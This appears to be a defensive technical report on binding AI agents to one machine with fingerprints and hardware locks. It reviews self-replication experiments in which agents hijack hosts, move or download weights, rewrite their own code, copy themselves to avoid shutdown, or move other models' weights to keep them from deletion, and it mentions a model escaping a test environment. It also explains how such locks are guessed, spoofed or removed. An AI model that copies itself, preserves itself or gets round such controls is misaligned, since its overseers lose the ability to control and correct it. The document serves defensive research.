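# Binding AI agents to one machine: hardware-locked licenses and configuration fingerprints against unnoticed copying

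## What it means to bind a program to a machine

Hardware binding makes a program usable only on a chosen machine or kind of machine. The program measures properties of the computer it runs on, such as the serial numbers of its parts, and compares the result with a value recorded earlier. If the two differ, the program stops. Inventors were already patenting versions of this in the 1980s to keep customers from running one purchased copy on many computers.

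The same technique might also work for controlling AI agents. A software agent is a program that pursues tasks by itself. Today it is usually a language model together with the code, credentials and stored state that let it act. Anyone who can read an agent's files can copy them, and the original keeps working as before, so the people responsible for the agent may never learn that a second one exists. Silent spread means that copies of an agent are running on other hosts without the knowledge of those responsible for it. A host is the machine an agent runs on, including its operating system.

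### The parts of an agent

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent as a language model that uses external resources, or "scaffolding", to reach the goals set for it. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes modules for planning, tool use and memory around the model. When the concern is copying, it is more useful to divide an agent by what a copier gains from each part and whether the owner can take that part back.

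The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. If the weights were secret, their spread is the most serious loss, because nobody can recall a copied file. If the agent uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, a copier can get them from a public site without touching the original host. Many agents hold no weights and instead send requests over the network to a model on a provider's servers. A copy of such an agent sends its requests to the same servers, where they may show up as unexplained use of the account.

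The surrounding code, often called the harness, contains the standing instructions to the model and the loop that passes the model's output to tools and feeds the results back. It is small, often public, and does little without a model. Credentials, by contrast, are the passwords, access tokens and network keys that let the agent read mail, change files or spend money. A copy that carries them acts under the original's name, and services treat both as the same authorized client. The owner can revoke the credentials once someone notices the copy.

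Someone who copies only an agent's software gets a fresh installation. Copying its stored memory as well produces a continuation of that particular agent, with its task lists, notes and any confidential documents it had collected. The two memories diverge after copying, so inspecting the original does not show what the copy has done since.

Computing power is the one thing an agent needs that nobody can copy. In the self-copying experiments reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), transferring the prompts, weights and harness is only part of the job. The copy must then set up inference, which means getting the model running on the new machine. One of the open-weight models the paper lists has 35 billion weights and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 70 gigabytes, which fits on such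 a processor but not on an ordinary office computer. An agent that brings its own model therefore needs a fairly expensive host, whose owner may notice the load or the bill, while an agent that calls a remote model can run on almost any machine.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication similarly, as an agent deploying its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. Neither definition mentions credentials or memory. That makes sense for testing whether a model can reproduce, but a company whose agent can pay invoices may well lose more from copied credentials than from the other parts. Which parts count as the agent also matters for the design of a lock, because locking one part leaves the others free to copy. If an agent uses an open-weight model and only its harness checks the machine, a copier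 can write another harness without the check.

### The lock in its simplest form

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, a slightly different input gives a quite different one, and nobody has a practical way to work backwards from the output to the input. An encryption key is a value that a program needs to make scrambled data readable again. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with its own operating system, running inside a physical computer. Its "serial numbers" are settings that an administrator can edit or duplicate.

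Suppose an accounting firm runs an agent that handles invoices on a workstation called Alder. On the first day, an administrator starts the agent in setup mode. The program reads the serial numbers of the main board (MB-4471), the disk (D-90213) and the graphics processor (G-5C07), joins them into one line of text and hashes the line. The result, which begins with 7c1e, is Alder's fingerprint, a value computed from a host's properties and used to recognize it. The program stores the fingerprint in a license file. This first measurement is called enrollment.

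Each later time the program starts, it reads the three numbers again, hashes them and compares the result with the stored value. On Alder the result is 7c1e, which matches, so the program continues. Then somebody copies the whole folder, including the license file, to another workstation, Birch. There the program reads Birch's serial numbers and gets a92d, which doesn't match the 7c1e in the license file, so it exits before loading a credential or sending a request to a model.

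The copying succeeded. Every file is on Birch, and a person there can open and study them. The lock prevented the program from running there. A practical advantage of this is that the firm can keep as many backups as it likes, and any of them will run on Alder.

The example also shows where the trouble lies. If the firm replaces Alder's disk, the hash changes as thoroughly as it did on Birch, and the agent stops on its rightful host. This is a false refusal, and it becomes more likely if the firm uses a configuration fingerprint, which covers software settings such as driver versions as well as hardware. The opposite error, false acceptance, occurs if Birch is a virtual machine to which somebody has given Alder's three serial numbers. And since the comparison is only a few instructions in a program that now sits on someone else's computer, that person can try to remove it. (One answer is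 to drop the comparison and compute a decryption key from the measurements, a so-called environmental key.)

### Product keys, passwords and permissions

A product key, the string of characters that a buyer types in when installing software, identifies a copy of the software but not the computer, so it is different from binding, though people often confuse the two. The U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island noted in *Uniloc USA, Inc., et al v. Microsoft Corp., et al* (2009) that no two Microsoft packages carried the same key. But even a unique key works on any number of computers unless something else counts the installations.

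Microsoft's Product Activation, introduced to stop such reuse, combines the two ideas by using a product key to identify the copy and a hardware ID to bind it to a computer. Linn (2011) describes the process for Windows XP and Word versions from the same period in *Uniloc USA v. Microsoft*, a judgment of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. The software forms a product ID from the product key, information on the CD and a random number, and a separate hardware ID from information about the computer. It sends both to Microsoft, whose server hashes them together with some further data, encrypts the result and returns it with the original data. The customer's software decrypts the returned hash, computes the same hash itself and compares the two. If they match, the product is active. Without activation, a customer could start Office 50 times or use Windows for 30 days before basic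 functions such as saving and printing stopped working.

A password also differs from a fingerprint in that it shows what the user knows, which can be passed on. If an agent stores its password in a file, copying the file copies the password. A fingerprint is not supposed to carry over to another machine, because the program computes it afresh from the machine each time. This holds only as long as nobody can feed the program false measurements.

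For agents, the most important distinction is between where an agent runs and what it may do. Hardware binding controls the first, while most current work on agent security concerns the second. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for comment on how organizations should identify, authenticate and control agents that have access to their systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Such controls and hardware binding do not replace each other. An agent bound to Alder, with permission to pay any invoice, can empty the firm's account without leaving Alder. An agent with narrow permissions on Alder may no longer be limited by them if it is copied to a host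 whose owner has set none. Binding also does not keep an agent from operating other computers over the network, since no copy of the agent runs on them.

### Origins in software licensing

A node-locked license ("node" is an old word for a computer on a network) is valid only on the machine whose fingerprint it names. The idea predates the patent most often associated with it. *Hardware Assist for Protecting PC Software* (Karp, 1991), an IBM patent based on a U.S. application from August 1987, proposed giving each personal computer a unique identification in read-only memory, which programs cannot overwrite.

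Another early patent, *Method of controlling the copying of software*, describes nearly the whole cycle of the Alder example. The program converts a "footprint" of the machine into a twelve-digit configuration code. The user sends this code to a central computer, by modem or telephone keypad, and receives a permission code. At each later start, the program recalculates the permission code from the hardware and stops if the result differs from the stored one. Two of the twelve digits come from the disk. Its magnetic coating is never perfectly even, so a test program can count the unstable spots and reduce the count to a number between 00 and 99. The inventors intended the scheme to allow unlimited backups on the approved machine and to block execution everywhere else.

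One of the patent's sample formulas for the permission code uses the percentage of free disk space. Read literally, this formula would have locked out the rightful user soon after they next saved a file. The patent suggests that the program might learn to accept normal upgrades but does not explain how.

The better-known inventor is Ric Richardson, an Australian who wanted to let musicians try his music software without losing sales. On his blog, Richardson (2008) recounts that in 1992 he asked an Apple manager whether anything in a Mac was unique to that machine. The manager said no. Richardson then found that certain hard disks carry their own map of damaged spots, which by his account changes with age and use. The earlier patent had relied on such flaws staying constant. *System for software registration* (Richardson, 1996), his U.S. patent 5,490,216, describes software that starts in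 a demonstration mode and unlocks full use only when a registration number computed on the customer's machine matches one computed by the vendor. In some versions, the software also derives an identifier from the hard disk or other hardware, checks it at each later start, and returns to the demonstration mode if it has changed.

So machine binding was an optional part of the invention. Richardson himself cites the "footprint" patent and objects that it identifies only the platform, whereas his own system registers the licensee. That distinction later mattered in court, when Uniloc, which held Richardson's patent, sued Microsoft over Product Activation. A jury awarded Uniloc $388 million. The trial judge overturned the infringement finding, and in January 2011 the appeals court restored it but ordered a new trial on damages. IPWatchdog (2017) reports that the patent office's appeal board found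 all 20 of the patent's claims invalid in March 2016, and that the Federal Circuit upheld the decision in October 2017.

Node-locking is still in ordinary commercial use. Rockwell Automation's *What is a "node-locked" activation?* describes two forms for the company's industrial software. One ties the activation file to a single computer. The other ties it to a dongle, a small device that must stay plugged in while the program runs, so the customer can copy the file to several computers but run the software only on the one with the dongle.

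All of these schemes targeted what Linn calls "casual copying", in which users install one program on several computers against the terms of the license. A lock that stops most of these users is worthwhile even if a determined expert can break it, because the vendor loses one sale and gains many others. But if an agent carries credentials or secret weights, even one broken lock may be unacceptable.

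### Origins in mobile agents

The second line of descent is 1990s research on mobile agents, programs that could suspend their work on one computer, transfer themselves to another and resume there, for instance to compare prices at several vendors. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999, NIST SP 800-19) defines a software agent as a program that can exercise a person's or organization's authority, work autonomously toward a goal, and interact with other agents. This definition also fits today's systems, although mobile agents contained no language models. For the report's purposes, an agent consists of code and state.

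NIST (2018) withdrew the report on August 1, 2018, because technology had become significantly more complex than the environment it treats, and announced that it would neither revise nor replace it. Its way of laying out the problem is still useful because it covers threats in both directions. An agent can attack its host by posing as another agent, using up the host's resources, or reading data it has no right to. A host can attack an agent by posing as a trusted host, refusing to run the agent, watching every instruction it executes, or altering its code and data. Someone who intercepts an agent in transit can also copy it, and Jansen and Karygiannis give the example of a captured "buy" order that the interceptor replays several times.

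The second direction is the difficult one for hardware binding, because a lock inside an agent is a set of instructions that the suspect host carries out. Jansen and Karygiannis conclude that an agent is "completely susceptible" to its host, and that it may be able to detect malicious behavior by the host but cannot prevent it. Most defenses of the time avoided this problem by assuming cooperative hosts. IBM's Aglets system, for example, let a host turn away agents that arrived from any machine not on its list of trusted peers. That helps little against unnoticed copying, because the receiving host may belong to the person who made the copy.

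The report's most practical suggestion was to restrict an agent's movement more as its task became more sensitive. A "window shopping" agent could travel among vendors to look at prices, because its owner could tolerate losing it. The agent that held the private key and signed the receipt would stay on its home machine.

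## Deciding which copying has to be stopped

The owner of an agent first has to decide where unwanted copies are likely to come from and what the copier will have. A check that stops an office manager who restored the wrong backup won't stop somebody who has taken over the server. A lock built to stop an intruder like that takes far more effort, which is wasted if restored backups are the real problem. The four most important things a copier can have are the agent's files, the contents of the machine's memory while the agent runs, administrator rights (the power to change anything in a host's operating system), and the use of the original machine.

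### Five sources of copies

Some extra copies are accidents. The accounting firm restores last night's backup of Alder to a spare workstation while Alder is in for repair, then forgets to switch the spare off. Or an administrator sets up five new computers from an image of Alder's disk, and each of them starts the invoice agent when it boots. Nobody in these cases is trying to beat the lock, so comparing serial numbers is enough on physical machines. It fails for virtual machines because a clone (a copy of a whole host) has the original's identifiers. If the administrator saved the virtual machine while it was running, the clone also contains its memory, including any keys and passwords the agent had already unlocked.

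A licensee who runs more copies than the contract allows owns the authorized machine and can see every value the lock reads. Most such licensees are casual copiers, and a simple lock usually stops them. But five agents running side by side on the authorized machine all pass the fingerprint check, so a vendor that charges per running agent also needs a server that counts them.

A thief may get the agent's files from a backup disk or an unprotected storage folder. The thief then has unlimited time to delete the fingerprint check from the program, or can read the weights with other software, but does not have the original machine. Encryption therefore helps a great deal as long as the key is not among the stolen files, and it helps most if a chip on the original machine holds the key.

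An intruder who controls the host is much harder to stop. The fingerprint matches because the agent is on the right machine, and the agent has already decrypted whatever it needs for its work. The intruder can copy weights and credentials out of memory and use them without the lock, or run the agent elsewhere and feed it false measurements. Some processors reduce this advantage with an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the host is not meant to read. The owner can also use a lease, a permission that expires unless a server renews it. A lease lets the owner cut off copies after they are made, if they still need the server.

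The agent may be in a weaker position than the thief or as strong a position as the intruder, depending on what its owner allows. An agent that calls a remote model has no weights to take, but one that runs its own model under an administrator's account can read everything an intruder could and edit the code that checks the machine.

| Source of the copy | Files | Running memory | Administrator rights | Original machine | Locks that could matter |
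|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental backup or machine image | Yes | Only if someone saved a running virtual machine | Irrelevant, since nobody attacks the lock | No | Fingerprint check; for clones, a lease |
| Licensee running extra copies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fingerprint check against casual copying; key in hardware and a counting server against a determined licensee |
| Thief with the files | Yes | No | Only on the thief's own machine | No | Encryption with a key that is not in the files |
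| Intruder who controls the host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the access lasts | Enclave for keys and weights; lease; revoking credentials |
| The agent itself | What its account can read | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Limits enforced outside the agent, then the same locks as for an intruder; none if it installs another model |

The last row is the only one an owner can improve without a lock. If a separate program serves the model and the agent's account cannot open the weight files, the agent has to break into its own host before it can copy them.

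### What agents have managed in tests

Several groups have measured whether agents can copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from 2025, consists of 20 evaluations and divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on other computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping a copy running without people regaining control of it. One family of tasks, directly relevant to locks, requires the agent to move a set of weights to another server past protections of varying strength, including encryption of the weights.

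The best of the seven models tested was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest variants, this was true in 9 families. All the models had trouble with the more realistic protections for weights, and they failed completely at a simulated identity check of the kind that financial services require. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to encrypt weights, but the models date from early 2025 or before and are several generations behind the current ones.

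The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. The Institute considered it unlikely that they would succeed under real conditions.

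Testing the parts separately can't show that a model is able to do the whole, because a model that can do every part may still fail to join them. If it can't do the parts, though, it probably can't do the whole. The method is still in use. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) estimates replication ability by combining success rates on tasks such as finding the agent's files and copying them between hosts.

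Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University (2025) tested self-replication from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They built agents from 32 open-weight models and told each agent to start a running copy of itself in a second container, an isolated environment on the same physical server. The instructions included a valid login for the service that assigned the container, so the agents did not have to break in. An attempt counted as a success if the model and the agent program were both running in the new container and answered a greeting.

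Each of the 32 systems had ten trials, and 11 succeeded at least once, although other passages of the preprint give the number as nine. The two best systems succeeded in seven trials, and a model with about 14 billion weights, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Pan and colleagues mostly left out closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, because a copied agent that calls a closed model still depends on the developer's server. If the developer shuts the server down, the original and the copy both stop.

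The experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026 by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, also required the agent to break into a second machine. The agent had to find a weakness in a web application there, take over the machine, install a model and harness on it, and get the model to answer requests. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reported that the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in one year. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36.

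Both percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused in 4 of 40 runs. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82, so its reported success rate of 33 percent falls to 15 percent when all runs are counted. The table shows how far five of the models got in the runs they didn't refuse.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Full control of the target | Weights on the target | Copy answered requests |
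|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

Opus 4 already took over the target every time, so later Claude models improved only at the next steps, moving the weights and getting them to run. A lock could act at those steps, but neither Palisade nor the Fudan group used one. The agents found the weights in ordinary files, copied them and started them.

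Palisade's researchers also ran a chain of copies across four rented machines. After a single prompt, an agent using Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States. The new copy then copied itself to Finland, and the copy there to India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. A success rate can't be estimated from one demonstration, but the researchers also ran repeated tests with containers. In those, the larger Qwen model completed the first step of a chain in 19 percent of non-refusing runs, the second in 9 percent and the third in 6 percent. If the steps were independent, that model would complete all three in about one of every thousand such runs.

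A team led from the University of Toronto let its agent run for much longer. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, and released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. They did this 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or 61.8 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor.

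Several times, the agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. Guan and colleagues concluded that no protection inside a virtual machine that the agent controls can count as a security boundary, and they enforced containment from the software layer beneath the virtual machine. The same reasoning applies to a fingerprint check in an agent's harness, because an agent that can edit the harness can also edit the check.

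### Another model in the copy's place

In the runs behind the 81 percent, Claude copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than itself. An agent that calls Claude or GPT over the network holds no weights, so Palisade's researchers placed Qwen's weights on the first machine and had the closed models install them on the second. Each successful run left a working Qwen agent there.

Even if Claude's weights had been locked to Anthropic's hardware, all 29 successful runs could have gone exactly as they did, because Claude's weights never moved. Locking the Qwen file on the first machine would not have helped much either. In some runs, the agent worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that the same weights were publicly available and downloaded them from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. The researchers saw this most often with Opus 4.6, the most successful model they tested.

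A lock restrains only programs whose maker applied it. This is the most important limit on hardware binding as a defense against spreading agents, and a better lock does not remove it, though a processor that runs only licensed programs would. Once an unlocked public model is good enough to continue a task, an agent can use it to spread and needs only its instructions, a harness and a suitable machine. Both harnesses that Palisade used with the Qwen models are open-source.

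The same limit applies to the Toronto worm, although its makers did apply a lock. Guan and colleagues set up a cryptographic attestation service that verifies where the worm is starting, to prevent anyone from accidentally running it outside the test network. This is a sensible use of binding and belongs in the first row of the table of copiers, but somebody who wanted such a worm to spread would leave the lock out.

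Models have also installed other models in experiments besides Palisade's. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems escaping control, cites experiments by Potter and colleagues in which models moved other models' weights to different servers to keep those models from being deleted.

Locking a strong closed model still has some value, because if the strongest weights can't run elsewhere, the copies are limited to what public models can do. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of runs, but the Qwen model it installed succeeded in only 19 percent when it attacked the same target. The two used different harnesses, so the comparison is rough. How long locking will help is uncertain, since the smaller Qwen3.6-27B already equaled GPT-5.4 at 33 percent.

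Substitution also doesn't supply a particular agent's credentials or stored memory. Suppose the accounting firm's payment credentials work only with a key in Alder's hardware. A Qwen agent on Birch may have the same instructions as the original, but it can't pay an invoice. For an agent built on an open-weight model, it therefore makes more sense to lock the credentials and stored memory than the weights.

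### How far the tests carry over

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, called the test environments "soft jelly" and said that even moderate monitoring might make the outcome far less scary, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Michał Woźniak, another outside expert, found the Palisade work interesting but saw no reason for security specialists to be seriously concerned, according to Večernji list's *AI se prvi put uspio sam kopirati na druga računala u testu*.

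*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledges much of this. Each target had one easy weakness and no firewall or intrusion detection. Each also stored a login for the whole machine inside the web application, which real applications rarely do. The prompt told the agent which machine to attack. Palisade's public simulator, which extrapolates from the tests, projects 13,000 copies within twelve hours for Opus. It assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and The Decoder reports that the researchers call the figure an upper limit.

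The Toronto network was also easy for the worm to spread through. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had active defenses. Guan and colleagues write on their project website that the network was a worst case because it had no internal divisions, and that even basic ones would have slowed the worm substantially. Without them, the worm took about five days to reach half the machines.

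These objections are good, but they concern the break-in. If a company gives its agent logins to a dozen servers, the agent doesn't need to break into them. Its situation is closer to the Fudan tests, where the agent had a valid login from the start.

Hardware is a separate obstacle, especially for the larger Qwen model, which takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end graphics processors. Palisade expects that finding vulnerable machines with suitable hardware would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. O'Reilly says nobody could quietly send 100 gigabytes through a company network for each new victim. Moving 119 gigabytes would fill a one-gigabit-per-second connection for at least 16 minutes, which a competent network team could notice.

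Two of the experiments weaken this argument. An agent that downloads its model from a public site does not send it from one victim to the next, and such a download looks ordinary on a machine used for AI work. In the Toronto experiment, machines without a graphics processor didn't need to store the model. The copies of the worm on them forwarded their questions to infected machines with a graphics processor, so the worm could also run on small networked devices. Each of Palisade's replications also took only 30 to 60 minutes, while the researchers cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

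Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They argue that the danger depends on an agent's surroundings and what it is trying to do, as well as on its ability to copy itself. They put 21 models in charge of services on a cluster, a group of computers managed together, and gave each model ten trials per task. In one task, the agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose, and it could start more instances of its own service to do so. The instructions never told it to replicate.

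The researchers combined three measurements into a score:

risk = R × (½ × O + ½ × N)

Here R is the share of trials in which the agent made at least one copy, O is the share in which it made more copies than the task required, and N is the total number of copies, rescaled to between 0 and 1. On the response-time task, Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in every trial, so R was 1 for both and does not distinguish them. The Qwen model exceeded the required number in every trial and made 66 copies in all, for a risk score of 1.00. Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded it and made 20, for a score of 0.05.

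The argument is right about excess copies, but the score is less suited to unnoticed copying. When the researchers forbade the agents to use cluster resources in a variation of the task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying altogether, and o4-mini's rate fell from 90 to 20 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial, but its overuse rate stayed at zero because it made no more than the task would have required. An owner worried about silent spread would object to even one forbidden copy.

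A machine lock would not have distinguished between these models either. If the owner enrolls every computer in the cluster, all the copies run on authorized hosts. If the owner enrolls only one, the lock may also block the extra instances the service needs.

An agent that can copy itself would not necessarily do so unprompted. Palisade instructed its agents to copy themselves. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on something else found a plan to shut it down and copied itself without being told to, but they had built the scenario to see whether this would happen. At the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had no evidence of models attempting to copy themselves spontaneously. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score on the institute's tests would not show that a model would try. The lack of evidence of spontaneous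 attempts is less reassuring than it sounds, since a person can tell an agent to copy itself with a single prompt.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

All the self-copying described above took place in experiments. O'Reilly told the Guardian in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this with locally run language models outside experiments. Guan and colleagues report that the Toronto group's worm has never run outside its test network.

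One well-known escape in 2026 involved no copying. According to Futurism, Anthropic reported that a preview version of its Claude Mythos model had broken out of a closed test environment, gained internet access and sent a message to a researcher's phone. Palisade's researchers point out that the model transferred no weights and made no replica.

*Signals in the Noise*, from June, states that current agents cannot yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. The statement rests on the AI Security Institute's work of 2025, which predates the Palisade results from May that seem to contradict it. It may also still be true of the whole task, which includes finding suitable machines and keeping the copies alive once people start looking for them. At the end of October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) still placed self-replicating AI in the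 near future, citing a warning from Anthropic.

None of this rules out that an agent copied itself in 2026. O'Reilly's remark covers only the first months of the year and only the cases he had heard of. A copy that nobody noticed would not have reached the news.

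## Measuring the machine and allowing for ordinary changes

A fingerprint should be the same every time the program measures the authorized machine and different on every other machine. These aims conflict because taking more readings makes the program less likely to confuse two machines, but more likely to reject the authorized one after a repair or update. The owner also has to consider whether someone without the machine could find out or guess a reading, and whether the reading is available where the agent runs. Many agents run in containers or on virtual machines rented from a cloud provider, where the program cannot read much of the hardware.

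### Stored identifiers

The easiest readings to take are numbers that a manufacturer or an operating system has stored. Disks and main boards have serial numbers. A network card has a MAC address, a 48-bit number that other devices on the local network use to reach it. Most operating systems also write their own identifier to disk during installation, often a long random number.

A part's serial number lasts as long as the part, and the system's identifier usually lasts until somebody reinstalls the system. Copying Alder's disk doesn't copy the main board's serial number. A full disk image does include the system's identifier, which sits in ordinary storage, and the volume serial number, which the operating system assigns when it formats a disk.

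A container shares the core of its host's operating system. The container software usually generates a network address for each container, may change it at the next start, and often hides the host's disk and board numbers. If the operator lets containers read those numbers, all the containers on one host get the same ones, so the fingerprint can't show whether the host is running one copy of the agent or twenty. On a rented virtual machine, the provider's software supplies the board and disk numbers. Providers also give each virtual machine its own ID, which is usually the best stored identifier available there. But it identifies the rental, and the physical computer underneath may change when the customer stops and restarts the virtual machine.

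### Unique but easy to guess

A serial number can be unique without being secret. It may appear on a label, in a purchase record or in an email to a support desk, and on many machines any program can read it. A network card sends its MAC address to the local network during normal operation.

A number may be easy to guess even if nobody has disclosed it. Entropy measures in bits how hard a value is to guess, and b bits means up to 2^b equally likely values. A MAC address is 48 bits long, but the first half normally identifies the manufacturer. Someone who knows the first half only has to guess the other 24 bits, which have about 17 million possible values. A computer can try them all in well under a second.

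Alder's fingerprint is only somewhat better. Suppose a thief has the license file, which contains the full hash, and knows the format of the serial numbers. The board number has four digits, the disk number has five, and the graphics processor number has four hexadecimal characters. There are 10,000 × 100,000 × 65,536 possible combinations, which is about 66 trillion, or 46 bits. A single graphics processor can compute a billion hashes per second, so it could try them all in about 18 hours.

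If the lock only guards against forgotten backups, it doesn't matter that the readings can be guessed, because nobody is trying to guess them. It matters a great deal if the program derives a decryption key from the readings, because anyone who guesses them then has the key. The random identifier created at installation is 128 bits long, so nobody can guess it, but a thief who has the disk image can read it from there.

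### Software settings

Most of the evidence on configuration fingerprints, which include software settings, comes from websites that try to recognize their visitors. Swift (2024), in *CPU-Auth*, reports that the output of FingerprintJS, a commercial fingerprinting tool, changed after he installed a new font. Vastel and colleagues had earlier collected nearly 100,000 fingerprints from 1,905 browsers. Some fingerprints changed several times a day, and the best algorithm followed the median browser for less than two months. An installed agent can measure steadier settings than a website can, but its host still gets regular security updates.

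Software settings also poorly distinguish machines that an organization bought and set up together. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) tried existing tools on four groups of identical university desktops. One tool, UniqueMachine, gave every computer in a group the same fingerprint, and two groups with different hardware even shared one. The paid version of FingerprintJS split a group of 15 into clusters of seven, seven and one, and in another group it distinguished only one computer from the rest. An office that installs twenty workstations from one disk image would have the same problem.

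The problem is worse in containers because most of the software versions are part of the container image, so anyone who copies the image also copies that part of the fingerprint.

Settings are more useful for checking the condition of a host than for identifying it. If the accounting firm wants its agent to run only with approved drivers, it can keep a list of approved versions separate from the hardware fingerprint, so that an update doesn't count as a change of machine. The firm can then add each new version to the list before installing it.

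### Differences between chips of the same model

No factory makes two chips exactly alike, and software can measure some of the differences. A graphics processor contains many execution units that calculate side by side, some slightly faster than others. DrawnApart, a method Laor and colleagues developed, measures these speed differences from an ordinary web page. The page has the graphics processor draw several points at once. One point requires a long calculation and the others almost none, so the total time depends on which unit handles the slow point. The page repeats the drawing many times with different slow points, and the list of times serves as the fingerprint. The times vary a little on every run, so a program trained on earlier measurements has to match them to a machine.

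In the laboratory, the method picked the right machine among ten identical Intel desktops 93 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Among 23 desktops of the next generation, it was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for guessing. These were the best results after the researchers tuned the method to each model.

To check that the graphics processor was responsible, the researchers swapped the hard disks of two computers, and the program still recognized both. They then put the disks back and swapped the processors, which contained the graphics units. This time the program identified each computer as the one its processor had come from. This is nearly ideal for a lock, since a thief with a copy of Alder's disk would gain nothing from it and the firm could replace the disk without trouble.

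The method's weak point is stability. After the computers restarted, accuracy in the first group fell to 50 percent, because some machines gave quite different times after each restart. A new major version of the browser lowered accuracy from about 90 to 60 percent. Laor and colleagues also collected 370,392 fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. With only one earlier collection from each device, the method identified the right device 5 percent of the time. This is about a hundred times better than chance and useful to an advertiser who combines it with other clues, but far too unreliable for locking software to one machine.

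A lock only has to check whether a machine is the enrolled one, which is easier than an advertiser's task. Swift tested this kind of check on processors. His program alternates heavy calculation with rest to make the processor change speed, and times a fixed piece of work throughout. The best classifier correctly judged whether two measurements came from the same device for 95 percent of pairs. It recognized every matching pair, but one in ten of the pairs it accepted came from different devices.

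Swift's result is weaker than it sounds. The scores of all three neural networks he tried are exactly what a sample of 40 pairs would produce, so they may rest on far fewer comparisons than the 9,448 in his validation set. He did not test devices of the same model separately or test how long a fingerprint lasts. He also notes that someone who intercepts a measurement can send it again later.

An installed program has more direct access to the hardware than a web page, so it may be better at telling machines apart. In the DrawnApart study, a prototype that used a more powerful graphics interface reached 98 percent accuracy on the first group of desktops in 150 milliseconds. Clock counts and rounding errors can also help to recognize graphics processors, mainly by kind. For now, timing is reasonable as one of several readings, but not as the only one.

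### Memory cells as fingerprints

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a component whose response depends on small manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce on purpose. The best-known kind uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside processors. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before any program has written to it. Most cells settle at the same value nearly every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. During enrollment, the program reads the memory after several power-ups to find which cells are steady.

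*Long-term continuous assessment of SRAM PUF and source of random numbers* (2020) requires that the response of one memory should be unpredictable even to someone who knows the responses of all the others. This is a stricter standard of uniqueness than a serial number has to meet, and serial numbers that a factory assigns in sequence would fail it.

It is difficult to read the cells before something overwrites them. In *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015) looked for start-up patterns in an AMD processor used in home computers. By the time the operating system started, some of the registers held scraps of text such as "GNU core", left by the program that loads the system. They found no usable pattern even at the earliest stages of the boot process. They did find one in an Nvidia GTX 295 graphics card, but not in a newer-generation card.

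*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) reviews 37 designs that use only software to get such responses from existing hardware. Two random patterns differ in half their bits on average. In the start-up memory designs with published figures, readings from different devices differed in about 43 to 51 percent of bits, while repeated readings from one device differed in no more than about 10 percent. This gap is wide enough to tell devices apart reliably.

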